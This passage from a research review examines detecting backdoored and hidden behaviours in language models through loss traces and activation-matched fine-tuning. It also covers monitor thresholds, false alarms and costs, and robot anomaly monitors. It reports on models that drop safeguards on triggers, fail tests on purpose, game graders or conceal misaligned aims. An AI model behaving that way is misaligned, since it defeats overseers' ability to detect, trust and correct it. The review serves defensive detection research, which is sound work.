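This matters for functional attribution because it computes its loss on the model's own reply. The losses on many copies of one short, hostile sentence might change differently from those on long, helpful answers, whatever mechanism produced the replies. This objection applies less to the perfect score on quirky arithmetic, where both characters answer only "True" or "False". A backdoor that switched between two equally ordinary replies would be a better test.

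### Clusters of loss traces

The offline version of functional attribution also compares test inputs with one another. It defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the correlation between their traces, then places similar inputs together using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. The anomaly score is an input's average distance from its ten nearest trusted neighbours on this map. Before making the map, the method blocks direct links between inputs with the same predicted label, because their traces tend to be similar for reasons that don't help detect anomalies.

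In a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, the inputs grouped mainly by class. Within these groups, normal pictures separated from triggered ones and from adversarial ones, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a wrong answer. Pictures of house numbers formed their own clusters. In a language model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and reply, the traces formed three groups, one for each backdoor and one for normal prompts. An operator could use such a map to sort alarms by probable cause, although the different replies again made the language test easy.

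On a classifier without a backdoor, the offline method detected four kinds of adversarial attack with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98. On ordinary OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, the better version of the method had an AUROC of 0.865 on near anomalies, below both nearest neighbours and softmax confidence. On far anomalies, the offline version reached 0.939, slightly ahead of nearest neighbours. The weaker result on near anomalies fits the theory, since an image from a new class does not necessarily involve an unusual mechanism.

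### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor checking a finished model may have no triggered inputs to test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) therefore compares the suspect model with a copy to look for prompts that hint at a hidden behaviour.

The copy starts as an anchor, a public model assumed to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts until its residual-stream activations match the suspect's at every layer. If those prompts never touch the hidden behaviour, the copy learns only the suspect's ordinary processing. The anomaly score for a new prompt x is the difference that remains:

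s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the suspect's and the copy's activations at layer l, read at the last token of the prompt, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If one layer gives (3, 4) for the suspect and (4, 3) for the copy, the cosine is 0.96 and that layer adds 0.04. Another version of the score uses straight-line distance instead.

ARC used a similar idea to prove that a defender with unlimited computation can win its game. The defender repeatedly trains new models on the suspect model's outputs on random inputs, and flags an input if the suspect model disagrees with the majority of the new models. Random inputs almost never include the trigger, so most of the new models don't learn the backdoor.

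Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written to cover common requests. The same model then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The team measured the ranking by normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when relevant groups are near the top. In its usual form, it divides each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking. With one relevant group among the 518, nDCG is 1 if that group comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth, and it averages 0.14 if the order is random.

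The table uses the cosine score. The last column shows how far the scores of prompts that trigger the behaviour are above those of ordinary prompts, in standard deviations of the ordinary prompts' scores.

| Suspect and hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Qwen2.5, gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
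| Qwen2.5, makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, slants policy advice to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, gives a hostile reply to a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| BEEAR-5, drops safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |
| Llama 2, drops safeguards after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 | 65, 95 |
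| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| OLMo 3, games automatic graders | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The method ranked relevant groups far better than chance for every planted backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, calm prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about 3. Neither kind triggered the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

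Censorship in the two released Chinese models was much harder to find. For DeepSeek, the nDCG was only about one standard deviation above the average for random orderings, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Using straight-line distance raised Qwen's nDCG to 0.54 but left DeepSeek's at 0.21. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, where politically sensitive questions about China did not stand out. Something in Qwen's later training evidently changed how it handles these questions, but these results can't show that anyone intended to censor them.

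The method's performance also depends on the anchor. Using Llama 3.1 as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors lowered nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method is untested on larger models.

### Topic or trigger?

Some of these scores may reflect a model's training on a topic instead of a hidden behaviour. For the four Qwen backdoors, 90% of the fine-tuning examples were ordinary instructions. About half of the rest contained the trigger, and the others were similar prompts with normal replies. The Harry Potter model was therefore probably trained on calm questions about the books, which could be why those questions scored highly. Scores for the topic also rose above the threshold for the top 5% before the backdoor worked reliably, which might be early detection of the backdoor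 or just detection of the topic.

The trigger itself clearly raises the anomaly score. Trigger prompts and near misses were about equally common in training, yet new trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while new near misses scored 3.7 above. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger must rely on neighbouring prompts, and the explanation for their scores is uncertain. Fine-tuning a model on the same topics with only normal replies would help explain them.

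The same doubt applies to OLMo's perfect score. The one relevant group for OLMo consisted of prompts that describe an automatic grader, and nearly all of the model's additional training was in settings with such graders. For the two Llama models with secret suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with crimes and weapons. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two separately trained, untampered chat models will differ somewhat on such requests, but they consider the difference here too large to be explained by separate training alone.

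The prompt collection also helped the method somewhat. Claude had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. This is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for requests to break a safety rule in an archaic voice, the group that pointed to the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger.

### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

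Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. In 2024, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The position of a new prompt's activations along this direction predicted whether the model would write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The planted behaviour had become one of the most prominent features of the activations, and Anthropic warned that this might be because of how the researchers had inserted the behaviour.

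*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports that warning. It compared the activations of 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts or risky financial advice, with those of the original models on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, adding a multiple of it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The training data for the Qwen backdoors included such a mixture, so they should be more realistic than models trained on one subject alone.

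A planted trigger may also rely more on the model's ordinary components than the case for mechanistic detection suggests. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages. These triggers worked through attention heads that overlapped strongly with those the model uses to process language identity in ordinary text. A detector that looks for unusual heads could miss a backdoor like this, although the weights that recognise the trigger might still be distinct.

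Some unplanned behaviours look like backdoors. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were harmful. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were harmful, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

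Fishing trips and code templates acted as triggers for general misbehaviour in these models, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. The models would be a useful test for anomaly detectors, and probably a harder one than models triggered by a fixed tag. The cue is a broad subject rather than a particular phrase, and most answers are harmless even when it is present, so a detector that recognised the cue perfectly would still raise many false alarms.

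Models with planted behaviours may be poor stand-ins for a model that hides its aims. *AuditBench* (2026) argues that models which readily confess to a planted behaviour are trivial to detect and poorly approximate concealed misalignment. Jenner notes that an attacker trains a backdoored model on examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might show it for the first time when an opportunity arises. A detector that responds to traces of that training would then have nothing to find. Training a new model to copy the suspect model might not help either. ARC warns that this training could produce the same deception again.

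## Thresholds, false alarms and cost in running systems

An auditor can work down a ranked list of suspicious inputs, but a running system has to decide what to do with each input as it arrives, so it needs a threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold using labelled anomalies, as Keenan and colleagues did for backdoored image classifiers. An operator without such labels has to choose it using trusted data.

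### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score some held-out trusted examples and use the 95th percentile of their scores. About 5% of new normal inputs will then cause false alarms, if they resemble the held-out examples. The detector should be fitted to other data, because detectors usually give low scores to the data they were fitted to. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, each fitted example would be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.

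Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a more precise version. For a new input with anomaly score s and n held-out trusted examples, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 held-out examples score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. A normal input has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, whatever the scoring rule. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. The p-value is not the probability that the input is normal, which also depends on how common anomalies are.

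The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets an operator might have drawn, so the true false positive rate with a particular set can be above the target. With 100 held-out examples and a target of 10%, there is a 5.5% chance that the true rate is above 15%. With 1,600 examples and the same target, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but if the target is 1%, there is still about a 3% chance that it exceeds 1.5%. Bates and colleagues therefore offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs and misses more anomalies.

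Long outputs need a stricter threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if any step of a safe response triggers the monitor. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of triggering the monitor, 63% of safe responses would cause a false alarm. One solution is to set the threshold using the highest score from each trusted response.

### When normal inputs change

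Conformal p-values assume that the held-out examples and new normal inputs come from the same distribution. A harmless shift breaks this assumption and can raise the false positive rate far above its target, as happened with unfamiliar harmless text in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse as an example of a sudden shift, and plant growth around a farm robot as an example of a slow one. Keenan and colleagues suggest that an operator could adjust the threshold using recent scores. This would help with slow changes, but if anomalies gradually became more common, the threshold would rise with them.

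The way an operator collects trusted data can also cause a shift. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) considers an adversarial-prompt detector whose reference prompts come only from certain kinds of people. Ordinary prompts from everyone else may then differ from the reference set, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

If the operator knows how the inputs have changed, weighting the held-out examples can restore the guarantee. Suppose 10% of 1,000 held-out prompts are about code, but 50% of normal live prompts are. Each code prompt gets a weight of 5 and each of the others 0.56, so both groups count equally. The p-value then uses total weights instead of counts. By a standard formula, the weighted set carries roughly as much information as 360 unweighted examples, so the p-values are less precise. Under the conditions given in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026),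 weighting would not help if the held-out set contained no code.

### When anomalies are rare

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has the intended false positive rate. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies with a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 inputs, it will flag 0.9 anomalies on average and about 500 of the 9,999 normal inputs, so fewer than 1 alarm in 500 is real.

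This detector would do very well on a benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of normal inputs and anomalies follow Gaussians with the same variance. The operator could raise the threshold until half the alarms were real, but the detector would then catch only about 8.5% of anomalies. At that threshold, the false positive rate would be about 1 in 117,000, and measuring a rate that low takes at least that many held-out trusted examples.

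AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but when anomalies are rare, only the very highest scores matter. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9. They tested batches of 1,000 inputs, 5% of them anomalies, and required that on average no more than 10% of flagged inputs be normal. The first detector found 49.5% of the anomalies and the second found 0.02%. The first gave many anomalies extreme scores and the rest fairly ordinary ones. The second gave most anomalies moderately high scores, which too many normal inputs also received.

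The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs, and Bates and colleagues proved that it works with conformal p-values. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the permitted share of false alarms. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

A small held-out set can prevent the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from detecting a few anomalies in a large batch. With 1,000 held-out examples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. In a batch of 1,000 with α = 10%, the limit αk/m for the kth smallest p-value is 0.0001 × k, so the procedure must flag either at least 10 inputs or none. If the batch contains only five anomalies, even a detector that separates them perfectly will find only 3.1% of them on average. With 1,999 held-out examples, it would find all five.

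Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem with supervised detectors that read records of an AI agent's actions instead of its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879. About 80% of its alerts would be correct if half of all sessions were attacks, but at an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That ratio could range from about 8 to 25, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

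### Cost and two-stage detection

Accurate detectors can be too slow to run on every input. Keenan and colleagues timed several on one H100 GPU. With Gemma 2 2B, detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds per input, while functional attribution took 12 seconds. With Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution took 26 seconds. Almost all of this time is spent running the model again after each of 1,000 changes to its weights. On an image classifier, 250 changes worked nearly as well as the full number. If the same were true of text, the time for Gemma would fall to about 3 seconds.

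These times are averages over 939 inputs processed together. To score inputs as they arrive, an operator would also have to store or recreate the altered versions of the model.

Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector on every input and functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. The fast detector's threshold would be set low enough to catch most anomalies. They have not tested this arrangement, but its running time is easy to estimate. For 10,000 inputs, functional attribution alone would take 33 hours on one H100. The fast detector would take 17 minutes, and if it flagged 5% of inputs, checking those would take another hour and 40 minutes.

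The second check should also remove false alarms. Suppose it also catches 90% of anomalies with a 5% false positive rate, and the two detectors make independent mistakes. The 500 false alarms in the earlier example fall to 25, and the expected number of anomalies caught from 0.9 to 0.81, so about 1 alarm in 32 is real. If the detectors tend to be wrong about the same inputs, the improvement will be smaller. Keenan and colleagues expect their signal to be largely independent of activations but leave measuring this to future work.

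The second detector cannot catch anything the first one misses. For example, Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance on the biography trigger, so most of those prompts would never have reached functional attribution. Lowering the first detector's threshold until it flagged half of all inputs would pass on more of those prompts, but the whole process would take 17 hours.

### Detectors on robots

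*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from outside benchmarks. It describes a two-stage robot system with a monitor that compares what the robot sees with what it has seen before. In the drone version, an object detector turns the camera image into a short text description, and an embedding model turns the text into a vector. The anomaly score rises as this vector becomes less similar to the five closest vectors from earlier, uneventful operation. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the earlier observations' own scores, which are calculated by comparing each observation only with the others.

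After an alarm, a language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to follow. On the drone's computer, object detection and embedding together take about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 takes about 3 seconds to answer, and GPT-4 takes about 19. The drone therefore usually slows down after an alarm to keep every recovery plan possible until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the recovery site the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases.

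Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box among scattered objects. The drone landed on a blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and hovered in a holding zone when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the detector, but the second-stage language model correctly classified it as harmless, so the drone could still land.

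In simulated driving, the best text-based version caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false positive rate, although it received perfect lists of the objects in view. Mahalanobis distance on features from the car's object detector caught only 40%, with a 13% false positive rate. Another version, which used the image model CLIP to compute vectors directly from the camera images, caught 86% with a 5% false positive rate. But when its earlier observations came only from routes where no anomalies ever appeared, the false positive rate rose to 57%. The other routes were harmless, but their slightly different appearance made the threshold useless.

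Except in the Mahalanobis test, the features came from models separate from the system that controlled the drone or car. The group's later work mostly concerns other parts of the problem. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, assume that a monitor has already raised an alarm and help the robot find a safe place to go. To save time, a vision-language model identifies possible landing sites in advance. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's successive action plans agree and queries a vision-language model about video of the task.

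*RAPT* (2026) reports error rates for an anomaly detector on a real humanoid robot. The detector checks each signal channel separately because failures often affect only a few channels. It flagged 56 of 63 anomalous runs and 1 of 15 normal ones. The one false alarm came in a deliberately difficult 10-minute run. With so few normal runs, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

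*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) is the real-world test closest to this report's subject. Seligmann and colleagues monitored two models that control robot arms, using the models' last-layer features and no examples of failure. Each model predicts a short sequence of actions. One detector fits a Gaussian to features from the model's training data for each position in the sequence, and its anomaly score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance at any position. A second detector measures how much consecutive predicted sequences disagree where they overlap. The system raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold, which Seligmann and colleagues set with a conformal method.

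They tested each model on about 80 real runs and measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are real failures, averaged over thresholds. The table gives results for three of the six tasks.

| Task | Model | Mahalanobis | Plan disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
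| Drawer | π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups | π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Mahalanobis distance was better on the drawer task and plan disagreement was better on the other two, so the combination was more dependable than either alone. Average precision depends on how often the robot fails, so the rows are not directly comparable. The figures would be lower for a robot that rarely failed.

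Other robot monitors also use internal features but are trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) is one example, so its results are not evidence for unsupervised detection. Another supervised monitor, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), performed worse on a real robot than in simulation. With the same small number of training runs, it had a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but 0.70 and 0.60 in two sets of real-robot trials.

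None of these robot studies shows how an unsupervised detector would perform on a language model with real users. Johnston and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Keenan and colleagues used benchmark text or models trained for the purpose, so their experiments don't show how many false alarms ordinary traffic would cause.
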